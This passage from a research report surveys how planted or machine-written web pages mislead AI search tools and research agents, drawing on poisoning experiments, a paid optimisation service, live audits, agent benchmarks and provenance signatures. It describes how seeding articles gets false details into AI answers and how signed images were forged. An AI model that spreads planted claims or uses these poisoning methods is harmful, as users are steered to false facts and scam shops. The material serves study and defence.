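Liu and colleagues then published 27 articles on nine platforms. A third of the articles described an invented engineering concept, the Cactus Gravity Protocol, and another third described an invented keyboard. The rest took a side in a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Every article contained made-up names and figures so that the researchers could recognise them in the tools' answers. They asked all ten tools about the three subjects for a week.

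Eight of the ten tools, all but Qwen and DeepSeek, cited an article about the concept within seven days. Only three tools cited an article about the keyboard, and only three cited one about the debate. Over all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated one of its made-up details. Liu and colleagues also give a much higher figure, 63% of answers about the concept, but it counts only the answers a tool gave from the day it first cited a planted article. After its first citation, Perplexity cited the concept articles in 37% of its answers but repeated none of their made-up details.

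The concept was the easiest case because no other page on the web mentioned it. A tool that looks for articles about the future of programmers finds plenty of other pages. Liu and colleagues think the lack of competition helps explain the difference, though the three subjects also differed in other ways. If they are right, users are most exposed to fabricated pages when they ask about something new, such as a supplement brand with no independent reviews.

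To see whether the result held more widely, Liu and colleagues invented ten more subjects, published three posts about each, and collected 210 answers per subject over a week.

| Invented subject | Tools that cited a post (of 10) | Answers that cited a post | Answers that repeated a made-up detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 8 | 58% | 56% |
| Snack shop | 7 | 51% | 48% |
| Abstract concept | 6 | 36% | 35% |
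| Television show | 6 | 30% | 24% |
| Bookstore | 5 | 36% | 32% |
| Soymilk shop | 5 | 35% | 30% |
| Theme park | 5 | 32% | 28% |
| Toy | 4 | 23% | 18% |
| Smart doorway latch | 3 | 22% | 17% |
| Aroma storage box | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues counted a subject as a success if even one of its 210 answers cited a post or repeated a detail from one, and nine of the ten subjects met that standard. With only ten subjects, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. No subject reached all ten tools, and in 51 of the 100 pairings of a tool with a subject, the tool never cited the posts.

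The storage box seems to have failed at the first step of the sequence, because the tools apparently misread its name or rewrote it into something else and so never searched for it. DeepSeek cited none of the ten subjects. It had also spread its citations most widely in March, which may have protected it, but one tool is too few to tell.

The choice of platform seemed to matter more than the number of posts. In five comparisons, Liu and colleagues placed one article about an obscure travel destination on a site the tools often cited and a matching article on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site did better every time. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any tool cited one, and 40 posts on a self-run blog produced no citation within a week. The tools seem to judge sites by a crude measure of reputation, which hinders an operator who posts on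 their own site but not one who posts on somebody else's.

Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after eleven days, but Doubao was still citing the concept four days later.

### Thirteen posts for $14

Businesses already sell this kind of visibility under the name generative engine optimisation. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers and paid one of them $14 to promote an invented method of medical imaging. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up terms. None of ten AI tools had any information about the terms beforehand.

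Liu and colleagues found one tool citing content from a single purchase from one vendor. This shows that the service exists and can work, but not how often it works. The vendor had a stock of older accounts with earlier posts about unrelated businesses, so distrusting new accounts would offer communities less protection.

Liu and colleagues avoided health, finance and politics for ethical reasons, so their experiments don't show how often a false medical claim would reach an answer when it competes with the many genuine pages on most diseases. They reported their findings to all ten companies.

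### When machine-written pages fill the pool

Liu and colleagues added a tiny number of pages to a web of billions. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work for the search company Naver, studied what happens when machine-written pages outnumber the rest in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and used Google to collect ten web pages for each. They then added machine-written pages one at a time, up to 20 per question, at which point 67% of the pool was machine-written. Two ranking programs, a standard keyword-matching formula and a language model, each picked a top ten.

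In the first version of the experiment, a language model wrote each new page by combining several of the real ones, as a content farm would. In the second, it wrote an eye-catching article without seeing the real pages, then replaced correct facts with plausible wrong ones. The table shows these pages' share of the top ten.

| Machine-written share of the pool | Combined pages, keyword ranker | Combined pages, language-model ranker | False pages, keyword ranker | False pages, language-model ranker |
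|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.1% |

Once the combined pages made up two thirds of the pool, each was about twice as likely as a real page to reach the top ten. The answers stayed about as accurate as before, at 68% with the keyword ranker and 70% with the language model. Accuracy was unlikely to fall, because 67% of the combined pages were correct, compared with 52% of the real ones.

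Yu and colleagues conclude that the diversity of sources collapsed and that the damage did not show in the accuracy results. They infer the collapse from the share of machine-written pages and did not measure diversity separately, but the inference is supported by the fact that the 20 new pages contained only what a model had drawn from the ten originals. If eight of the top ten pages agree, they may therefore all be rewriting the same two or three sources, though in this experiment the rewriting was honest and did no harm.

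The language-model ranker's success against the false pages is encouraging, but it may have rejected them for matching the questions badly rather than for being false. They probably did match badly, since a model wrote them without using the real pages. Even the keyword ranker, which takes no account of whether a page is true, gave each false page only about an eighth of a real page's chance of passing when the false pages were most numerous. False pages that answer the question directly would be a harder test. The false pages that passed the keyword ranker lowered accuracy only from 68% to 66%, because the model that wrote the answers almost never cited them.

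### Answers built on a tool's own writing

If people publish what a chatbot tells them, the chatbot may later retrieve its own answer as a source. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated this for 1,019 questions, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the marketing firm that counts machine-written articles. For each question, a model wrote ten answers from pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited. Druck and Smith then had the model expand one or more of the answers into articles, added the articles to the sources, and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds.

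About 80% of the 1,528 simulations ended in "collapse", meaning that all ten answers named exactly the same items if the question asked for a list, or that a model judged the answers to be paraphrases of one another if it didn't. In the most realistic version, new articles had to compete with the old sources in a search, and 74% to 83% of simulations still collapsed.

When Druck and Smith replaced a single original source with a page the model had written, the share of list questions with identical answers rose from 3% to 23%. The models cited their own pages 39% of the time, compared with 9% for other machine-written pages and 7% for human ones. Part of the gap is explained by the models' own pages answering the questions more directly. But even among pages with the highest scores for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited their own 38% of the time and the others 13%.

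Druck and Smith measured how varied the answers were, not how accurate, so their simulation shows that answers become arbitrary but not that they become false. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different streamers remaining, and "Half-Life" disappeared from the answers about the best video games, although every answer had named it at the start. A user who gets the same list three times will reasonably think the matter is settled.

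The simulations leave out the new human writing that would keep appearing on the real web, and they use models that companies have since replaced. It is unknown how often live tools retrieve their own writing. A detector classed 43% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for Druck and Smith's questions in June 2026 as wholly or partly machine-written, up from 39% in January. That is well above the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for web pages in August. The gap is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that ranking raises the machine-written share, but the two estimates used different detectors, and Druck and Smith asked mostly for product comparisons and rankings.

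### Audits of live tools

Shopping questions are a good test because a fake shop costs its victims money. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that sells brands protection against counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

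Podqi profits from concern about fake shops, and its definition of a risky site included abandoned web addresses, which a fraudster might take over later. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, adds that the risky share fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, and that Podqi used prepared questions, not real purchases. He reports that risky sites turned up about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. They were most common in answers to questions about regional shops or international delivery, where they appeared 16% of the time. Some of the brands had no regional shop, so there was no genuine page to find, as with the Cactus Gravity Protocol.

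In a narrower test, the security company Netcraft found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers to questions about the login pages of large banks and shops (*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*).

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about the claims and images it was investigating and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok, for example, called an AI-generated video of a small boat crossing the English Channel real, and one Gemini model cited fake news articles as evidence. Some answers improved after Full Fact published its own findings, but Grok continued to call a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant genuine. The 39 errors don't give an error rate, and they come from material Full Fact had picked because it was misleading people. Google and OpenAI also object that Full Fact tested their models through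 the interface for programmers, which differs from the apps most people use.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the best evidence on the other side because it compares AI tools with ordinary search. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots with 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots refuted the stories about three quarters of the time. They left a story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results, which counted as a failure only when every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the plain links, and Microsoft Bing's missed most of the falsehoods. An earlier audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January.

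The availability of reliable sources can explain why these audits reached different results. NPR tested propaganda about events that journalists had covered, and NewsGuard had already refuted it, so the tools had reliable pages to retrieve. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Both conditions apply to a small brand's shop in another country.

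### Repairs before the model reads anything

One proposal is to keep bad pages out of the search index. Yu and colleagues suggest using lightweight filters to flag fluent text with few references before a search engine stores it, and watching for automated accounts that regularly publish falsehoods. They have tested neither idea. Druck and Smith discuss filtering out everything that a detector classes as machine-written, but point out that writers can easily fool detectors, and that a person who rewrites a chatbot's answer by hand passes on the same content undetected. Such a filter would also remove accurate pages, such as opening hours that a clinic manager drafted with a chatbot, while keeping a lie that a seller typed himself.

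*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), a study of tools that recommend products, tested ranking pages by origin. It reordered the ten retrieved pages by who controls publication, with editorial sites first, company pages next and users' posts last, and left their content unchanged. This helped in every case on six models whose weights anyone can download, but it didn't solve the problem. It worked better than telling the model to be wary of unfamiliar brands, which made matters worse with closed commercial models.

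Reordering search results can help only where better pages exist. If every page about a concept comes from its inventor, the inventor's pages fill the top ten in any order. Reordering also makes honest people harder to find, since a patient who describes her own recovery on a forum ranks below a shop that sells the pills. Editorial control doesn't guarantee reliability either, since sites that had it copied Metehan Yesilyurt's invented statistics.

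Liu and colleagues propose limiting how much any one site can contribute to an answer and checking pages more closely when they appear suddenly or in clusters. They have not tested either idea. A per-site limit would be less effective against posts like the 13 they bought, which the vendor spread over five platforms. Closer checks on clusters would have been more likely to catch those posts, which all appeared within 28 minutes. But honest reports of an earthquake also arrive in a burst, so the same checks could hold back accurate reports when users most need them.

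A tool can also decline to answer. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. To do this on its own, a tool would have to detect that it had found nothing trustworthy, and some newer models seem able to. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports a marketing agency's test of nine models. Six nearly always recommended an invented company from simulated search results, while the newest, Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out because it could not verify that the company existed.

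## How language models weigh sources that disagree

The pages a language model reads often contradict one another, and the model has to settle on one answer, which the user will probably assume reflects all of them. An ideal reasoner would give more weight to better sources, multiply the likelihood ratios of independent ones and count copies once. She would still sometimes be wrong, for instance if a seller had written every page about a product. A model's wrong answer is therefore an error of reasoning only if the pages it had read, or could easily have found, supported a better one.

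### Who says it and how often

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, drawn from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model read two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. Schuster and colleagues then put the name of an invented source above each table and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer.

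Overall, the models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking is a reasonable starting point, since a civil registry should be more reliable than a stranger about someone's date of birth. But anyone can type "Civil Registry" above a table, and someone who runs many fake accounts can use them as followers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the claimed origin of evidence affects how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing confirms that origin. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were especially likely to follow a false claim that looked like the official output of a lookup tool.

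Schuster and colleagues tested whether the number of sources or repetitions could outweigh the type of source. They presented one government table alongside a conflicting table from social media accounts, and varied the number of accounts and how many times their table appeared.

| Accounts that disagree with the government | Times their table appears | Average shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
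| Two | Twice | 33.9 |
| Two | Once, under both names | 6.2 |
| One | Twice, under the same name | 30.0 |

An ideal reasoner would treat the two rows with two accounts alike, since they contain the same information, and would ignore the repeated table from a single account. But showing the table twice made every model prefer the social media claim, even when one account had posted both copies. Adding a second account without a second copy shifted preferences by only six points, and the models still preferred the government's claim. That small shift is defensible, because two anonymous accounts may belong to one person, but the 30-point shift from repeating the table is an error. People make a milder version of it, as in the experiments where four articles citing one economist persuaded readers almost as well as four citing different ones.

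Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources on each side, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the bias but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. The instruction probably fell short because the bias is not a mistaken belief about evidence, which a sentence could correct. Models moved towards a repeated table even more strongly when neither side had a source. They also had to answer immediately, without any step-by-step reasoning in which to apply the instruction.

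Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest of the 13 models, to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the tests used governments and social media accounts. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from a shift of 45.9 points to about 9.6 in comparisons between a government table and one with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

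The experiment used one small model choosing between tidy tables, and Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting the duplicates would have worked just as well in such a simple setting. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) takes that approach, using software to group records by the claim they make before the model reads them. Both methods depend on recognising which pages are copies, and copies on the web are seldom identical.

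### Reprints and shared sources

Copies are common even where nobody is trying to deceive. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article in another outlet. Most were news-agency stories, or articles that outlets shared with a sister paper or licensed from elsewhere.

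They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The table shows how many each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from three outlets | The same three, with a note that all reprint one story | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
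| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models had no way to know the truth, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so accepting a false claim here is not an error in itself. Someone who reads an ordinary fact about a stranger in one newspaper usually believes it, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The errors show up when the columns are compared. The note says that three reports are really one, and an agency story that three papers reprint is still one report, so acceptance should return to the level for a single report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 practically ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it and accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% of them when given one report.

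Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave more weight to differently worded reports than to identical ones. Different wording is not a reliable sign of separate reporting, because a language model can reword a story for almost no money. When Metales and colleagues had three models rewrite 200 articles each, their text-matching program linked none of the rewrites to their originals.

They had more success with a test that looks for new names. An independent report of an event usually mentions some people or places that an earlier report left out, while a rewrite seldom does. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, used both tests to find copies, and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. Without this filtering, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were straight copies, 14% when they were rewrites, and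 34% when the rewriter had added invented details. Neither test detects outlets that agree on a lie without copying one another. The filtering also lowered the share of true claims that the models accepted by 2 to 10 percentage points.

These four models date from 2024 and 2025. Some newer ones handle shared sources almost perfectly when they know how the sources are related. In late October 2026, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*) began tests in which models received six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. Reports from the same source shared their errors to a degree that ranged from 0 (independent) to 1 (exact copies). The prompt included all of this information, so every question had an exact Bayesian answer.

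The table converts the weights that Shao and colleagues calculated into likelihood ratios for three agreeing reports from one source. The last column shows the effect of telling the model to use only one report from each source, which is a common instruction.

| How far the three reports share errors | Correct ratio | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Counting each source once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6.4 | 11.2 | 1.9 |
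| 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.9 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct ratios almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 consistently gave too much weight to agreement, treating three copies as nearly three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed close to the starting probability regardless of the reports. Haiku and Luna ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so their larger errors may be due to that setting as much as to the models themselves.

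Telling models to count each source once made the best ones worse. Opus 5.5 and Sol followed the instruction exactly, which typically put their answers off by about 21 percentage points when the reports were independent. Haiku did better with the instruction when the reports were copies and worse when they were independent. A blanket rule against counting repeated claims can therefore discard real evidence.

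Knowing how sources are related is the hard part, and search results don't include that information. Even when models have it, they don't always use it. Shao and colleagues cite *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) as showing that a model can recognise that reports share an origin and still fail to act on it.

### One false summary among true records

Search agents run many searches before they answer, so they could in principle work out for themselves which pages to trust. *DRNoise* (July 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether they do. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single page gives the answer, so the agent has to combine entries from supplier lists, certificate registers and delivery logs. Two separate chains of these records lead to the same supplier. The altered version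 of the task adds one page, a short trade-press review that names the wrong supplier.

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Drop (points) | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
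| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost little only because it could do few of the tasks to begin with. The four stronger models lost 66 to 88 points. Even when the same false claim came from an anonymous forum post, GPT-5.4 switched to it on 54% of the tasks it had solved, compared with 84% for the trade review and 83% for an official-looking audit report.

### Finding a refutation and using it

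An agent can fail in this test because it never finds a record that contradicts the false page, or because it finds one and gives the false answer anyway. *DRNoise* separates the two with a formula. Let $r$ be the chance that the agent finds a refutation before it stops searching, $\delta_0$ the chance that it gives the false answer if it has not found one, and $\delta_1$ the chance if it has. Then

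$$P(\text{false answer}) = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1.$$

A larger search budget can only help by raising $r$, and an agent that stops of its own accord never spends the budget. Suppose that refuting the false page takes $m$ steps. Before each search the agent stops with probability $u$, and each search it does make completes a step with probability $p$. However large the budget, its chance of reaching a refutation cannot exceed

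$$\left(\frac{(1-u)\,p}{u+(1-u)\,p}\right)^m.$$

With five steps, a 20% chance of stopping each time and searches that always succeed, this comes to 33%. If only half the searches succeed, it is 13%. An agent that accepts the false page whenever it stops early would then be wrong most of the time, even if it never believed a claim it had seen refuted and solved every task when the false page was absent. Nobody has measured $u$ and $p$ for real agents, so the formula shows what can happen but does not predict any model's score.

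With the false page present, GPT-5.4's average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, though it was allowed up to 100. It retrieved at least one accurate record in every task, but it found a complete chain of them in only 16 tasks, compared with 45 without the false page. When it was given all the records, it got 100 out of 100 tasks right without the false page and 91 with it. So it can usually reason correctly from the evidence, but it stops collecting evidence once a page gives it an answer.

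Stopping early can be reasonable. A trade review that answers the exact question is decent evidence, and a busy person might well accept it. But another search would have taken the agent almost no effort, and an ideal reasoner would have kept searching before making a decision about a safety certificate. Some failures can't be justified this way. In one run, GPT-5.4 retrieved a record showing that a supplier's delivery, due at 11:30, arrived at 12:06, but still named that supplier as the one whose shipments were all on time.

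More specific instructions helped more. Asking GPT-5.4 to verify its answer against the evidence raised its score with the false page from 12 to 28 out of 100. Warning it that summaries might be wrong, and telling it to follow the underlying records where they conflict, raised the score to 67. Requiring it instead to cite two independent records raised the score to 64. These more specific instructions describe the trick the benchmark uses, so they would probably help less against one the user had not foreseen.

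### A false page at the top of the results

In DRNoise, the truth is scattered over many records. It is easier to find in *Synthetic Web*, a March 2026 benchmark by Shah and Ozgur. They had GPT-5 write four miniature webs, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 sites, and asked 587 questions about them. In the altered version, the first search returned one extra article at the top, which gave a detailed false answer.

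For example, one question asks for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles on different sites put it at $2.5 million. The planted article says this figure is a common mistake and the real one is $8.7 million, and it cites a nonexistent study. GPT-4o ran a single search, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and gave the same wrong answer.

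| Model | Correct without the planted article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 (2025) | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 (2024) | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents barely searched more when they met a conflict. GPT-5, for example, averaged 6.45 tool calls without the planted article and 6.61 with it. The agents' stated confidence also stayed high. People who answered 50 of the questions with the same search tool got 98% right without the planted article and 93% with it. The sample was small, and each person saw both versions of every question, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. Even so, the gap between people and agents is too large for these limitations to explain.

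This is a reasoning error if the articles are treated as independent. If each of the five has a likelihood ratio of 3, four articles supporting the true figure and one opposing it multiply the odds of that figure by 27. The agents made this error even though their prompt included instructions to be sceptical and compare sources.

OpenAI has since released newer models, including the GPT-6 models that Shao and colleagues tested. The evidence on the newest models comes mostly from narrower tests, such as one in which Claude Fable 5 refused to recommend an invented company it could not verify. These results suggest progress in weighing evidence, but they do not show how long the newest models keep searching after a page has given them an answer.

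### Checking before and after

Tools that write long research reports have more chances to catch a false claim, because they plan, search and take notes before they write. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, in July 2026, running each with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. A single misleading document got its false conclusion into 54.7% of the reports, compared with none when there was no such document. Adding up to four more misleading documents made little difference.

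The models could recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues had kept a document only if five models with search tools, including the three used in the research systems, had all classed it as false. A model can thus reject a document when asked to check it but accept the same document when writing a report, which suggests that the research systems did not check whether the documents were true.

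The document's timing mattered more than its position in the search results. Its conclusion got into 40.5% of reports if the system received it before starting research, and 85.5% if it arrived just before the writing. Research done after the system receives the document apparently displaces some false claims. Position made little difference, with rates of 66% for documents near the front of the list and 65% for those near the back. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents rely heavily on the top result, but they tested only that position, and Zhu and colleagues' result counts against the idea, at least for these systems. Documents that looked like research papers had the highest rate, 61%, compared with 37.5% for social media posts.

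Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies on DeerFlow. Before the research, they told the system to treat everything it found as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it. After the research, a second agent checked the report claim by claim. Without either remedy, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The instruction alone lowered the range to 37–57%, and the check alone lowered it to 20–58%. With both, the range was 15–62%, and Intern-S1-Pro did worse than with either remedy alone.

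The checking agent's work was not independent of the report, because it used the same model and searched the same collection. The collection still contained the misleading document, so the agent could find the false claim again and count it as confirmation. This limitation would be common in practice.

Longer research does not reliably help either. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (May 2026) checked whether the pages that research agents cite support the claims attached to them. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on the right subject, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the problem. Unlike DRNoise's agents, which stopped too soon, these agents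 had trouble keeping track of what they had read.

### Where an ideal reasoner would fail too

Better reasoning helps only if the pages a model reads contain some evidence of the truth. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, July 2026) tested 12 search systems with documents that a language model wrote for the test. When every document was false, the systems answered almost no questions correctly about obscure subjects, for which they had no knowledge of their own. On better-known subjects, GPT-5 mini still got 60% right, probably from memory.

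An ideal reasoner's one clue would have been that the false documents contradicted one another. She could have searched several times, noticed this and declined to answer. But a fabricator who writes all the pages can easily make them agree. The benchmarks that show models reasoning badly also depend on limited fabrication. *Synthetic Web* has one false article against several true ones, and DRNoise's false page is always a summary. A language model can write four supporting articles, or a delivery log with the right times, as easily as it writes a review. An agent that had learned to trust records over summaries would then follow the false log, and so would an ideal reasoner who had no other way to check it.

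A person would fall for plausible falsehoods more often than absurd ones, since she starts out closer to believing them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found the same pattern in models, which adopted a source's mistake more often when it matched a wrong answer they already leaned towards. An operator can find out which wrong answer a model leans towards by asking it.

Language model agents can accept a false claim even when most of their search results are genuine. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of the ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were. If the genuine results did not mention the claim, the agents may have been reasonable to believe the only page that did.

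Models are clearly worse than an ideal reasoner at saying that the evidence does not settle a question. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with the option "Can't be answered". Faced with two contradictory tables and no sources, the OLMo 2 models gave that option a probability of about 1% or less, and even Qwen2.5 32B, the most cautious model, gave it only 59%. In Rousseau and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini on its lowest reasoning setting declined to answer 22.5% of the time when given documents from notorious fake-news sites, compared with 14% when the sources looked trustworthy. Search-R1, an open system, answered just as readily in both cases.

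## Proving who said something and where it came from

When a fabricator writes every page on a subject and makes the pages agree, neither a person nor a language model can find the lie by reading more carefully. Both need a fact about the page or its author that the fabricator could not have faked. Engineers have designed tools that tie a file to the device or organisation that made it, mark or detect machine-made content, or limit each person to one account. Legislators in the European Union and California now require some of these tools.

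### Signed records of origin

Provenance is checkable information about who made a piece of content and how it was altered. The main standard for recording it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The group calls these records Content Credentials.

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard. Leica sold the first such consumer camera in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash in a record with statements about the picture, such as when it was taken, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If she crops the picture in a program that supports the standard,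 the program signs a new record that lists the original as an "ingredient". The record of an AI image can include the user's prompt.

A reader also needs to know who owns the signing key. A certificate authority confirms this, and C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it accepts (C2PA, 2025). Trust in every signer starts from that list, as it does from the seed in a trust network.

With a valid record, the reader can tell that the file has not changed since it was signed and that a recognised device or program signed it. She may not learn who was using that device or program, because C2PA leaves the names of people and organisations to optional extensions. If a publisher adds its name, she can tell which channel the file came from even when she finds it elsewhere. In the earlier example, three in ten clips with a broadcaster's logo were imitations, which cut a clip's likelihood ratio from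 9 to 2.5. A signature that imitators can't copy would bring the ratio back to 9.

The ratio is no higher than 9 because the broadcaster can still be wrong. C2PA says its records do not show whether content is true. A photographer can sign a picture of a staged scene, and a fake think tank can sign its reports. Signing does make it easier to keep track of a source's record, since a signer who keeps the same name cannot easily blame an impostor for a lie.

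### Where the signatures fail

The signatures are weaker than the cryptography behind them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to fool the programs that check signatures. Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. A second approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional for privacy reasons.

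Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the date on a signed image without the checking tools detecting the change. They changed the location on a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The camera had left the location outside the signed part of the file so that owners could remove it. Records can also expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Under C2PA, a trusted timestamp keeps a record valid after its certificate expires, if someone adds the timestamp before then.

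Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism or legal evidence. Most of these faults look fixable. For example, the standard could require every tool to check for revoked certificates. Google and C2PA adopted some of the suggested fixes, but the April 2026 version of the standard addressed none of the remaining concerns.

It is hard to keep a provenance record attached to a file. Taking a screenshot removes the record, and so does uploading the file to most sites. The AI Incident Database describes a *Washington Post* test in which reporters posted a signed AI video on eight social media platforms. None kept the record or let users see it.

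### What a missing signature tells a reader

A reader who finds no record on a photo learns something only if genuine photos usually have one. Write $h$ for the share of genuine news photos that reach her with a valid camera record, and $k$ for the share of fakes that do. Finding a record multiplies the odds that a photo is genuine by $h/k$, and finding none multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-h}{1-k}.$$

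The table assumes that one fake in a thousand gets a valid record, as the Nikon image did.

| Genuine photos that arrive with a record | Odds multiplied by, if the record is there | Odds multiplied by, if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 950 | 0.05 |

If only 2% of genuine photos arrive with a provenance record, a reader who starts at even odds and finds no record should still think the photo 49.5% likely to be genuine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a record "silent when absent", which is about right while records are rare. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also treats a missing record as leaving an image's origin unresolved. If 95% of genuine photos arrived with a record, a missing one would be strong evidence of a fake.

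A valid record also becomes weaker evidence more easily when few people use the standard. If forgers got records onto one fake in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the 20 in the first row would fall to 2.

Widespread use of credentials would create a different problem. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that it does not want a two-tier system in which unsigned media are universally less trusted. But a missing record can be evidence of fakery only to the extent that such a system exists. Under that system, a witness whose phone is too old to sign her footage, or who deleted the record to protect herself from the police, would look like a forger.

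The standard also does little for plain text. It works for documents such as PDF files, but a forum post has nowhere to store a record, so the standard cannot help the reader of the joint-pain forum.

### Watermarks in AI output

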